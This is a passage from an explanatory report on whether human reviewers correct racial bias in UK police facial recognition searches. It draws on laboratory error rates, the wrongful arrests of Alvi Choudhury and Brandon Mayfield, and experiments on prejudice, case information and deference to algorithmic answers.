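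| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers is nearly 140 times the rate for white volunteers, but that ratio is too uncertain to rely on because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. This is what one would see if all the white false positives came from a single volunteer. There is clearly a gap, since the difference between white volunteers and the others was highly significant. The ratio is about ten at 0.75 and between four and five at 0.70.

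Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio between the rates for Black and white volunteers but increases the harm. The gap between the two rates widens from about 5 percentage points at a threshold of 0.80 to 39 at 0.70. With no threshold, every search would return strangers and both rates would be 100%, so judging the system by the ratio alone would make its worst setting look like its fairest.

These rates don't measure how often real police searches go wrong. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while images from shop cameras often aren't. The national database also holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, so there are far more chances for a stranger's image to score above any given threshold.

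The Home Office said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police were using a threshold at which the racial gap appears. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut the false positive rate for Black people from 5.5% to 0.6%, but the software would have missed another 16 true matches in every thousand.

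A false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, not the person in the probe image, who is usually an unidentified suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person searched for. The laboratory estimated which groups the top-ranked false candidates would come from if police searched for people from each group in proportion to its arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up about 7% of those arrests but 27% of the false candidates, while White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. The actual shares will differ because the laboratory used a database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.

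### Review as the answer to biased software

The laboratory tested only the software and did not examine whether human operators corrected its bias. Yet human review was central to the official response. The Home Office cited visual checks by a trained user and an investigating officer, and said the police were confident that their established training and practices protected the public from the bias. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

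Police forces had already cited human review as a reason to accept more biased results. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied against it. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, adds that the forces thought the bias posed little risk because human operators would make the final decision about an arrest.

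This argument is partly right. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include an offender, and a reviewer who rejects most of the strangers on it prevents most of the harm. But the forces were relying on reviewers to cancel a large inequality, which they could do only by being far less likely to accept a false match of a Black person than one of a white person. The research gives no reason to expect that. If the other-race effect affects matching at all, it would make most white reviewers more likely to accept a false match of a Black person than one of a white person.

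Other public bodies were less reassured. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed to have only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, wrote of a "concerning in-built bias" and said police had apparently deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

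### Whether people and software make the same mistakes

Reviewers and software could both make more errors on the same groups, for example on Black faces. They could also make errors on the same individual pairs of faces, which would be more damaging because the reviewer would then catch none of the software's errors.

Older evidence shows that face recognition software can have something like an other-race effect. Jeckeln and colleagues describe a 2011 comparison in which researchers combined algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one system, and algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into another. The Western system did better on white faces, and the East Asian system on East Asian faces. People were slightly better with faces of their own race, while both systems did much worse on the other race. If a country's reviewers and software have both learned mainly from local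 faces, they will tend to be weak on the same people.

That pattern is not universal. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found racial differences in nearly all of the 189 algorithms it tested, but the groups with the worst results varied from one algorithm to another. The British results also differ from what a simple other-race effect would predict. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. For Asian volunteers it was 3.0% for women and 5.3% for men. Nothing in the research on people suggests that white reviewers find Black women much harder to tell apart than Black men. Human reviewers and algorithms may well both have trouble with Black women's faces in Britain, but their weaknesses match only loosely.

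Ritchie and colleagues found that a neural network's representations of pairs of faces were strongly associated with how similar people thought the faces were. This fits the finding that reviewers struggle most with the lookalikes that software scores highest. But the network performed exceptionally well with both Black and white faces, so the match between its representations and people's judgments did not give it a racial bias.

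In Jeckeln and colleagues' 20 difficult pairs of photographs, people found the Black and white pairs about equally hard. An older open-source network, which had played no part in choosing the pairs, scored a perfect 1.00 on the white pairs but 0.72 on the Black ones. Two leading commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no errors on either. Whether the Black pairs were harder therefore depended on which person or program was comparing the faces.

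The perfect scores are more useful as history than as evidence that face recognition is now fair. Only 10 of the 20 pairs showed different people, and only five of those pairs showed Black people. A system that makes no errors on five pairs may still produce many false matches when it searches millions of photographs. The images were all taken from the front, and Jeckeln and colleagues warned against concluding that face recognition had become racially equitable.

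To settle whether human review offsets or compounds the software's bias, researchers would need to show reviewers of several races the false matches that one system produces in each racial group at the same threshold. Edakoth and colleagues had suitable volunteers and false matches but did not compare results by race. Without that comparison, there is not enough evidence to claim that human review has either effect.

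### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In December 2025 the police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, though they put this down to luck more than design. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury on 8 January 2026, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice from Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers handling his claim.

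Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, was working at his parents' home in Southampton when Hampshire officers came to the door. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, which he says he had never visited. A retrospective search had matched him with camera footage of the burglar. He offered proof that he had attended work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but the officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, until about 2 a.m.

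In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report Choudhury's account of the images. He said the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair, whereas Choudhury has a beard. He saw no resemblance except the curly hair. When he asked officers at the station whether the man looked anything like him, they laughed. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he was not the suspect once they looked at the footage and his picture. He assumed that the investigating officer had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him.

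Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the facial recognition match and "was not influenced by racial profiling". However, the force had accepted in a letter to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The officer who handled his complaint saw no need to raise it for wider learning, because the technology was already under review at a strategic level.

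The officers' own visual assessment can't show that race played no part, although the force seems to have treated it as evidence of this. The other-race effect would operate in that assessment, and prejudice could influence it too. Even if the denial of racial profiling is true, the other-race effect remains a possible cause, because a reviewer can confuse two South Asian men without holding any view about South Asians.

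Choudhury's description doesn't establish the cause either. He compared the burglar with his own face in 2026, but the photograph in the database dated from 2021, when police wrongly arrested him. If the reviewing officers relied on that photograph, they were looking at a man of about 21, who may have resembled an 18-year-old much more closely. However, Choudhury says the interviewing officers told him they could see the mistake from a picture. If so, the faces were probably not impossibly hard to tell apart, which would point to a careless check, or one that relied on the software's answer, at least as much as to poor perception of South Asian faces.

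To attribute the error to the other-race effect, an investigator would need to know who made the comparison, what race they were, which images they saw and how accurately they match South Asian and other faces. Even then, a single mistake might have another cause, because people often confuse unfamiliar faces of their own race, and white suspects can have lookalikes too.

The case does show that a visual check can fail when the software proposes the wrong man from a group in which it makes more false matches. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences and held for 13 hours. Wilding reports that the man was 32nd on the list of candidates. Whoever picked him passed over 31 people whom the software had ranked as more similar, so the mistake did not come from simply accepting the top result.

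Two arrests cannot show how often reviewers fail, or whether they fail more often with Black and Asian people. The known cases come from people who discovered that a search had led to their arrest and then found a lawyer. Calculating error rates would require records, broken down by race, of both the false candidates that reviewers accepted and those they rejected.

Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection law, his right to private life and the Equality Act 2010. The equality claim makes race a legal issue in the case, so it could reveal more about how the officers reached their decision.

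iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026) concluded from the police inspectorate's November 2026 warning that the people who decide whether a match justifies a police visit do not always have clear guidance. The same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

The Home Office also plans to use an Idemia algorithm in a new national facial matching service, and says that police can run the replacement at settings with no significant demographic variation. If that holds in real searches, reviewers will see fewer innocent Black and Asian people among the possible matches. But they will be no better at telling the remaining lookalikes apart, and forces could still undo much of the gain by lowering the threshold to get more suspects.

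## Prejudice, crime stereotypes and information about the suspect

Thames Valley Police denied that racial profiling had influenced the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. Such a denial is hard to check in a single case. Psychologists have instead measured racial attitudes in groups of people and tested whether the more prejudiced ones misidentify Black faces more often.

### Racial attitudes and mistaken identification

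For years, prejudice seemed not to affect identification. Meissner and Brigham's 2001 review found no link between the other-race effect and people's self-reported racial attitudes. But Edlund and Skowronski (2008), in *Eyewitness Racial Attitudes and Perpetrator Identification*, counted only two studies in that review that had tested whether prejudice affects the identification of suspects. Both showed witnesses an array of photographs that always included the culprit, so they were a poor test of how prejudiced people behave when everyone in the array is innocent.

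Edlund and Skowronski ran two experiments with students in Illinois. Each student watched a seven-second video of a man shooting a woman, in which his face was visible for about a second and a half. The gunman was Black in one version and white in the other, and the researchers had chosen actors who otherwise looked very similar. A few minutes later, the students tried to find him in a line-up of up to six photographs, all of men of his race. For some students, the line-up did not include him. The students also filled in a questionnaire about race and took an implicit association test. This test measures how much more slowly people sort names and words when Black names share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words.

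In the first experiment, 677 students saw the photographs one at a time. The more prejudiced students were more accurate with the Black gunman, while prejudice made no difference with the white one. The result narrowly missed statistical significance on the questionnaire (p = 0.054). It was significant on the implicit test, but the pattern held only for participants who were not Black. The more prejudiced students also made fewer false accusations when the gunman was absent, so they were not simply readier to accuse a Black man. In the second experiment, 474 students saw all six photographs at once, and neither measure of prejudice was significantly related to accuracy.

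After seeing the results, the researchers guessed that prejudiced people half expect a gunman to be Black and so take in a Black gunman's face more easily, much as chess players remember familiar patterns of pieces. They also conceded that one Black actor and one white actor are a narrow basis for conclusions about Black and white faces.

Vitriol, Appleby and Borgida (2019), in *Racial Bias Increases False Identification of Black Suspects in Simultaneous Lineups*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied 252 students and then 400 adults recruited online, all of them white Americans. Participants answered questions about race and returned at least two days later for a memory test. They looked at five Black faces for a few seconds each and then tried to pick them out of five line-ups, each with six photographs shown together. They did the same with five white faces. Each participant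 therefore made ten decisions, whereas Edlund and Skowronski's participants each made one.

The students' false identification rate was 27% for Black faces and 20% for white ones. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a "symbolic racism" scale falsely identified Black faces about five percentage points more often in the student sample and about four points more often in the online sample. The scale measures how strongly people agree, for example, that discrimination against Black Americans no longer exists or that racial inequality comes from moral failings in Black culture. Scores had no significant relation to errors with white faces.

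This effect is small, with attitudes accounting for only about 3–5% of the variation in false identifications, but it appeared in both samples. A link with implicit attitudes appeared only among the students. Those whose implicit test showed a stronger preference for white faces made more false identifications of Black faces, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Vitriol and colleagues examined 32 relationships between attitudes and performance in the student sample, so one or two would probably look significant at that level by chance.

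The researchers also tried to activate crime stereotypes in some students. Before seeing the faces, these students did what looked like an attention task, in which crime-related pictures flashed up for 25 milliseconds, too briefly to recognize. They falsely identified Black faces about eight percentage points more often than students who had seen meaningless images. They were also worse at distinguishing the Black faces they had seen from new ones, though not significantly (p = 0.07). The crime pictures made no difference with white faces. The researchers could not repeat this part of the experiment online because they could not control participants' screens well enough, so the evidence comes from one student sample.

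### Why the line-up studies disagree

| | Photographs shown together | Photographs shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Edlund and Skowronski | No relation between prejudice and accuracy | More prejudiced witnesses more accurate with the Black gunman |
| Vitriol and colleagues | More prejudiced participants made more false identifications of Black faces | No relation, in an unpublished earlier study of 697 adults |

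The two teams also disagree about why earlier researchers had found nothing. Edlund and Skowronski blamed the practice of showing the photographs together, while Vitriol and colleagues blamed showing them one at a time. They probably had different studies in mind, but their work does not show that either format protects Black suspects from prejudiced witnesses.

Vitriol and colleagues have the better evidence on photographs shown together, since they used more faces and found the same result in two samples. Edlund and Skowronski collected only one decision from each student, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. The two studies also used different questionnaires, and people who score highly on one may not score highly on the other.

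Even so, the evidence does not establish that prejudice causes the errors. Researchers cannot randomly assign racial attitudes, and white people who score highly on symbolic racism may simply know fewer Black people. Vitriol and colleagues asked participants about interracial contact but left their answers out of this analysis. They propose that prejudiced people have had less practice at telling Black people apart because they have spent years sorting them into a category instead of attending to them as individuals. If so, part of a prejudiced reviewer's problem would be an unusually strong other-race effect.

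Vitriol and colleagues also found no relation in either sample between symbolic racism and the criterion, which is lower when people are more lenient. Prejudice therefore does not seem to work mainly by making people more lenient. In the online sample, people with higher symbolic racism scores were worse at distinguishing Black faces and recognised fewer of the faces they had seen, so telling them to be more cautious would not help much.

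### From witnesses to reviewers

All of these are line-up studies, which test memory, whereas reviewers compare two images side by side. If prejudice affects how people take in or store a face, it may have much less effect when they have nothing to remember. The increase of four or five percentage points may therefore not carry over to reviewers.

Direct tests of prejudice in people who review algorithmic matches are hard to find. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had people judge faces alongside an algorithm's answers, but they studied deference to the algorithm, not racial attitudes. A suitable experiment would measure reviewers' attitudes well beforehand, give them false matches of equal difficulty from several racial groups, and check whether the more prejudiced reviewers accepted more false matches from one group.

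Edlund and Skowronski noted that prejudice did not lead to more false accusations of Black men in their experiments "when all targets in the photo spread are the same race". A witness who dislikes Black people has no reason to prefer one of six Black men to another. The same limit applies to police candidate lists, because most of the false candidates in a face search belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. General hostility to that group might make a reviewer more willing to choose someone, but it would not determine whom, whereas information about each candidate can.

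### How a criminal record can change a comparison

Many face recognition systems display what the police know about each candidate, such as previous arrests. Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which such information changed what people saw. In 2002, Bressan and Dal Martello showed people photographs of adults and children. People found a pair more alike if they believed the two were parent and child, and this belief affected their judgements more than actual kinship did. In 2009, Charman and colleagues asked mock investigators to compare four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of a criminal. The investigators saw the strongest resemblance in whichever suspect the researchers had picked at random and described as the choice of two eyewitnesses.

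Information about a suspect can sway professionals too. According to Stewart and Kukucka, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had already judged, but this time the examiners believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Neither the evidence nor a difference in skill can explain the changes, because each examiner was looking at the same prints as before. People are not perfectly consistent, so the examiners might have changed some of these judgements even without the new information. But the case information had more effect on difficult prints than on easy ones, and false matches from a large database are usually difficult.

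It may seem odd to call a criminal record irrelevant. A man with two convictions for robbery is more likely than most people to have committed a third, and an investigator would be foolish to ignore that. The trouble comes when the record enters the case twice. Suppose that, before anyone compares the faces, the odds that a particular candidate is the robber are 1 to 100. A careful comparison finds a resemblance that is 50 times as likely if he is the robber as if he isn't. His record makes his guilt three times as likely again. Multiplying these gives

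(1/100) × 50 × 3 = 1.5

or odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. If the reviewer has already let the record inflate the resemblance by a factor of three, and the investigating officer then adds the record to the reviewer's conclusion, the odds become 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The officer has no way of noticing, because the reviewer has reported only that the faces look alike. The numbers are invented, but the error is the same with any others.

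A reviewer can treat groups unequally in this way without being prejudiced against any of them. The reviewer in the first section accepts 20% of false matches with a neutral criterion and 34% after becoming more lenient. Suppose a criminal record produces this leniency, and the screen shows a record for 20% of the innocent candidates in group A and 40% in group B. The reviewer then accepts about 23% of the false matches in group A and 26% in group B. The gap is modest because most candidates in both groups have no record on the screen, but it would add to any bias in the software. It would also reproduce any bias in whom the police had arrested or the courts had convicted.

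### Three innocent candidates

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether such details affect the review of a face search. Their 149 participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 36, and 69% were white. The researchers had excluded seven others who guessed the study's purpose. Participants believed they were comparing two face recognition programs. For each program, they saw a surveillance image from a real criminal investigation and three candidates the program had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found the candidates through a reverse image search and kept those that a group of students rated as most similar. All three were presumably innocent, so choosing any of them was a mistake.

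In one task, the suspect and the candidates were Black men and the crime was robbery. Participants read that one candidate was on parole after convictions for similar crimes, another was already in prison when the robbery took place, and a third had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers shuffled these descriptions among the three faces for each participant, so no face had an advantage overall.

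| Description | Average similarity to the robber (1–7) | Share of the 84 people who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The other 65 participants correctly said that none of the three was the robber. Of those who chose someone, 43 chose the man with past convictions, more than chose the other two combined. The effect on perceived similarity was less certain. The difference between the convicted man and the Coast Guard man was significant on its own (p = 0.028), but the overall test across all three descriptions was not (p = 0.058).

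In the other task, the candidates were white men and the crime was an armed robbery. The candidates were given "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, again at random. Participants rated the man with the highest score as looking most like the robber, with an average of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest. Yet the scores had no effect on whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84. One possible reason is that all three scores seem high, so a participant who took 84 out of 100 as good evidence would have had no strong reason to choose the man with 98 instead.

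The experiment cannot show whether a criminal record biases reviewers more than a score does, or whether Black suspects are more exposed to this bias than white ones, because every candidate with a life story was Black and every candidate with a score was white. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that their mostly white participants may have found the Black faces harder to compare and so relied more on the life stories. They also suggest that stories may influence people more than numbers do, or that race and the type of information may act together. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show both kinds of information with faces of both races.

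There was also no group that saw the faces without any descriptions, so the researchers showed that a criminal record changes *which* innocent man people choose, but not that it makes them choose an innocent man more often. If the same 84 people would have picked someone anyway, and had spread their choices evenly, each man would have received 28 votes. In that case, the record shifted 15 accusations to one man from the other two. That would be bad for people with convictions even if the total number of errors stayed the same, and it would not show up in a statistic that counted only how often reviewers were wrong.

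The participants were not very attentive. Twenty-two chose a man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that some noticed the word for prison but missed the dates, and so mistook his alibi for a sign of guilt. In a check at the end, participants judged whether six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept them all. They argue that careless participants usually weaken an effect. This is reasonable, but careless participants may also be more likely than professionals to rely on a simple cue such as "convicted".

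An anonymous peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's study objected that facial examiners work methodically, feature by feature and sometimes together, whereas the study's participants made quick judgements more like those of passport officers. The participants also judged only one list of each kind, so they could not learn how far to trust the information. Stewart and Kukucka reply that many real users have no training either, citing a US government audit. It found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

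They also doubt that expertise protects people from bias, and cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. However, this is only one study of a different task. Examiners do tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should spare some innocent candidates regardless of the information in their files.

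### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

Researchers control what reviewers know in an experiment, but in a real investigation information reaches reviewers at different times and from people who have already acted on their earlier conclusions. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) uses interviews and documents from every stage to trace this process for a fingerprint.

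In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent digital images of them abroad through Interpol. At the FBI's laboratory, an examiner named Terry Green marked the main features of one print and searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned a list of 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI had his prints because police had arrested him as a teenager for burgling a car, although he was not convicted.

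The list gave no names. When Green decided that the prints matched, he knew only the candidate's FBI reference number and that the print came from a left index finger. He then looked up the record, which gave Mayfield's name, arrest and army service, but nothing about his religion or his Egyptian-born wife. The laboratory did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim. A face search cannot hide a candidate's race from the reviewer in this way.

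Green erred mainly because the two prints were remarkably similar. Examiners compare prints by the points where ridges end or split, and Mayfield's finger had ten such points in nearly the same arrangement as the finger that had left the Madrid print. A database of that size can turn up a very close lookalike, just as a large database of faces can. After finding the ten points, the FBI's examiners began to reason backwards from Mayfield's print. They took its clear features and thought they saw them in blurred parts of the Madrid print, until they believed the prints had more than 15 points in common. The inspector general called this circular reasoning and considered it a significant cause of the error. Examiners can reason this way without relying on a stereotype if the candidate already looks like a match.

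The ridges in the upper left of the print did not correspond to anything on Mayfield's finger, and under the FBI's own rules a single unexplained difference should have ruled him out. Green explained the difference as a second touch by another finger or another person. Little evidence supported this, as the ridges ran consistently across the place where the two touches supposedly met.

A second examiner, John Massey, who had 35 years' experience, confirmed the match on 19 March, knowing that Green had already made the identification. Their unit chief, Michael Wieners, also looked at the prints and agreed, although he later said that the upper left corner had given him "heartburn from the get-go". He admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased his review. We don't know whether Massey was biased in the same way, because he declined to be interviewed. The inspector general did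 not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because an independent expert appointed by the court in May made the same mistake.

The inspector general also did not find that the horror of the crime had led the examiners to declare a match. Green knew from the start that the prints came from the Madrid bombings, yet he ran searches on at least seven other prints from the same investigation without declaring a match. If the context had made him much more lenient, he would probably have made more than one false identification.

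### How Mayfield's religion entered the case

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance on the day of the verification. By that evening its agents knew he was a Muslim. The next day they learned he had represented a convicted terrorist, Jeffrey Battle, in a child custody dispute. They secretly searched his home and office and found nothing linking him to the bombings and no evidence of recent travel abroad. The match nevertheless shaped how they read this lack of evidence. One agent remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer". An affidavit for his arrest suggested he might have travelled on false documents, an inference the inspector general found to be unfounded.

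On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". This was the laboratory's best chance to discover its mistake. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints but kept to the theory of a second touch, and within two days the laboratory told other parts of the FBI that it was absolutely confident in its identification. It had not yet asked the Spanish examiners for the full basis of their doubts, and it did not give the prints to another examiner.

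Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match. The Spanish examiners had found eight similar points but also several differences, including in the upper left corner. They agreed to look again. The FBI later told the court in an affidavit that it believed the Spanish police had "felt satisfied" with the identification, and the judge wrongly took this to mean that they agreed with it.

By the time Spain objected, the laboratory had heard what the agents in Oregon had learned about Mayfield. Wieners told the inspector general that if the print had belonged to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error. The inspector general concluded that Mayfield's religion and his work for a convicted terrorist had probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider,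 but that the main causes were the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its examiners.

| Stage in 2004 | Did those responsible know his religion? | Inspector general's conclusion about its role |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and verification, 16–19 March | No | None |
| Decision to investigate him, 19 March | No | None |
| Laboratory's response to the Spanish objection, from 13 April | Yes | Probably contributed, but not the main cause |
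| Surveillance, searches and arrest, up to 6 May | Yes, from the first day | A factor for some officials, but not an improper influence |

The last of these conclusions is the most open to dispute. A prosecutor called Mayfield's beliefs a "mildly corroborating factor". An FBI analyst said that his religion "bolstered" the fingerprint evidence, and that it would have been "puzzling" if the laboratory had identified someone who was not a Muslim. The US attorney for Oregon said that Mayfield's conversion to Islam "couldn't be ignored". But the agent in charge of the squad said her team would have pursued a Christian just as hard, and an official at headquarters said the same of a librarian in Iowa. The inspector general accepted that the fingerprint had driven the investigation and found no evidence that Mayfield's religion had prolonged it. However, that judgement relies heavily on what officials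 said they would have done with a different suspect.

There was some reason to treat Mayfield's religion as corroborating, because the Spanish police believed that radical Muslims had carried out the attack, and a Muslim suspect fitted that theory better than a Lutheran one would have. But his religion was not evidence of whether the fingerprint on the bag was his. Once the laboratory learned of his religion, the same information could count twice, first as a reason for agents to find him suspicious and then as a reason for examiners not to doubt their match. The agents were suspicious of him only because the laboratory had said it was certain of the match.

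The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect. It held him as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court needs, because officials did not think they had enough evidence to charge him. He spent two weeks in jail, at first confined to a cell for up to 22 hours a day. On 19 May, the Spanish police identified the print as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. A judge released Mayfield to his home the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

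ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* reports that Mayfield said through his lawyer that the inspector general's findings confirmed "he was the victim of religious profiling". The findings do not support that claim for the original match, which the examiners made without knowing his religion. They support it better for the five weeks between the Spanish objection and his release, when the laboratory had good reason to doubt the match and knew a good deal about him.

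## Deference to the system's answer

Michael Wieners admitted that respect for two colleagues had biased his review of the Mayfield fingerprint. Most reviewers also have to decide whether to disagree with an earlier answer, but theirs is a match proposed by software. Psychologists have measured how much such an answer sways people by printing one beside two faces and varying whether it is right.

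### An answer beside two faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screen that officers use to supervise automatic passport gates. Students at the University of Kent judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person, as 195 of the 210 pairs did. Each pair carried a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with 30 new students.

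In the first version, they told students to ignore the labels. Students still correctly rejected only 61% of pairs of different people when the label was wrong, compared with 69% when it was right. In the second version, the researchers warned that some labels were wrong and asked students to check each pair carefully. This is closer to what employers ask of reviewers, but the labels had a larger effect:

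| Pair | Right with correct label | Right with "unresolved" | Right with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

In a false match, the reviewer sees two different people labelled "same", so the effect of that wrong label matters most here. With no label, students accepted 31% of pairs of different people as the same person. They accepted 52% when the pairs were wrongly labelled "same", while correct "different" labels barely helped them.

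In the third version, students saw no wrong labels during the first two thirds of the task, and during the first third they also learned after each pair whether they had been right. In the final third, their accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. That figure is shaky because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, giving 30 judgements in all. But an officer at a real gate would see a far longer run of correct answers before a wrong one. Fysh and Bindemann cite an estimate from the European border agency Frontex that gates wrongly accept an impostor 0.1% of the time, and note that one officer may supervise up to seven gates at once.

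Howard and colleagues tested 376 volunteers in Maryland on 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. One group judged the faces without help. The researchers told a second group that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third group that a person had. For each pair, half of the volunteers in these two groups saw the label "same" and the other half saw "different", so any difference between the two halves' answers must come from the label and not from the faces.

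| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Fysh and Bindemann had suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should lower sensitivity (d′) whenever there is a label. Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in d′, and a sensitivity measure that uses the whole answer scale varied by less than 0.02, but the criterion did change. Volunteers apparently compared the faces as well with labels as without, but needed less resemblance to judge two faces the same when the label read "same" and more when it read "different".

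The researchers describe this as a shift of a full step on their seven-point scale, but they are referring to the cut-off near the middle, where one step separates "I am not sure" from being somewhat certain that the faces show the same person. The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step.

It made almost no difference whether the answer supposedly came from a computer or a person. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false acceptances by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 in the person group. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, while only 8% of those asked about computers distrusted computers. "Automation bias" may therefore be too narrow a name for this effect, because people leaned towards an earlier answer regardless of its source.

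Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decision from their volunteers, who accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes as matches. An officer answering a live alert already knows the algorithm's decision, because the system sends an alert only when it finds a match. If that knowledge shifted the officer's cut-off for accepting a match as much as the "same" label did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, the 21% would rise to about 27%. If the effect were as large as in the second version of Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, it would rise to about 40%.

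### When the system is nearly always right

The labels in both experiments were wrong much more often than a good system would be, and the researchers placed the errors without considering which faces software tends to confuse. Carragher and Hancock addressed both problems by starting with a real neural network. It had correctly classified all 168 pairs in a standard test, so in most of their experiments they made some of its least certain answers wrong. Online participants judged half of the pairs alone and the other half with the simulated system's answers. In the experiments below, participants knew exactly how accurate the system was.

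| Simulated system | Participants alone | Participants with its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% accurate | 75% | 83% |
| 97.6% accurate, with similarity scores | 76% | 87% |
| 92.9% accurate | 77% | 84% |
| 54.8% accurate | 74% | 74% |

An accurate system made people better at the task, but they still did worse than the system alone. Participants who saw its answers could have scored 97.6% by copying every one. They overruled many correct answers, yet also became more likely to accept wrong ones. When the system wrongly called two different people "same", accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 in a group that received no help. This comparison is based on only two such pairs.

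The nearly useless system did not worsen people's performance, even when the researchers said only that it would be right on "most" trials. People can apparently sense how reliable a system is, perhaps because they notice when it gets an easy pair wrong. They defer only partly, and how much depends on their experience with the system as well as what they have heard about it.

Carragher and Hancock conclude that the human operator limits the team's performance. This is true of overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether review serves its purpose. Suppose half of all pairs show the same person, the system is right 97.6% of the time, and the reviewer has the d′ of 1.39 that Howard and colleagues' volunteers had without labels. Suppose also that the pairs the system gets wrong are no harder for the reviewer than the others. To make the fewest mistakes overall, the reviewer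 should accept the system's answer of "same" unless the faces look extremely different. This reviewer would let through about 98% of the false matches, and the team's accuracy would hardly differ from the system's.

A reviewer of ordinary ability who wants a high average score should almost always accept the system's answer. Disagreeing more often makes sense only if a false match is much worse than a missed one. That is a reasonable view before an arrest, but a reviewer who holds it will score worse than the system on a test that counts both errors equally.

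*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes an experiment in which 160 people worked with a system that was 95% accurate. People who trusted automation more gained more from its help, although the average participant still did worse than the system alone. Because the system was right 19 times out of 20, higher average accuracy mostly reflects a greater willingness to accept correct answers. A trusting reviewer could therefore improve their average while catching fewer false matches. A few participants reached 100%, so people can accept all the right answers and correct all the wrong ones, at least on a short test.

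### Scores and rankings

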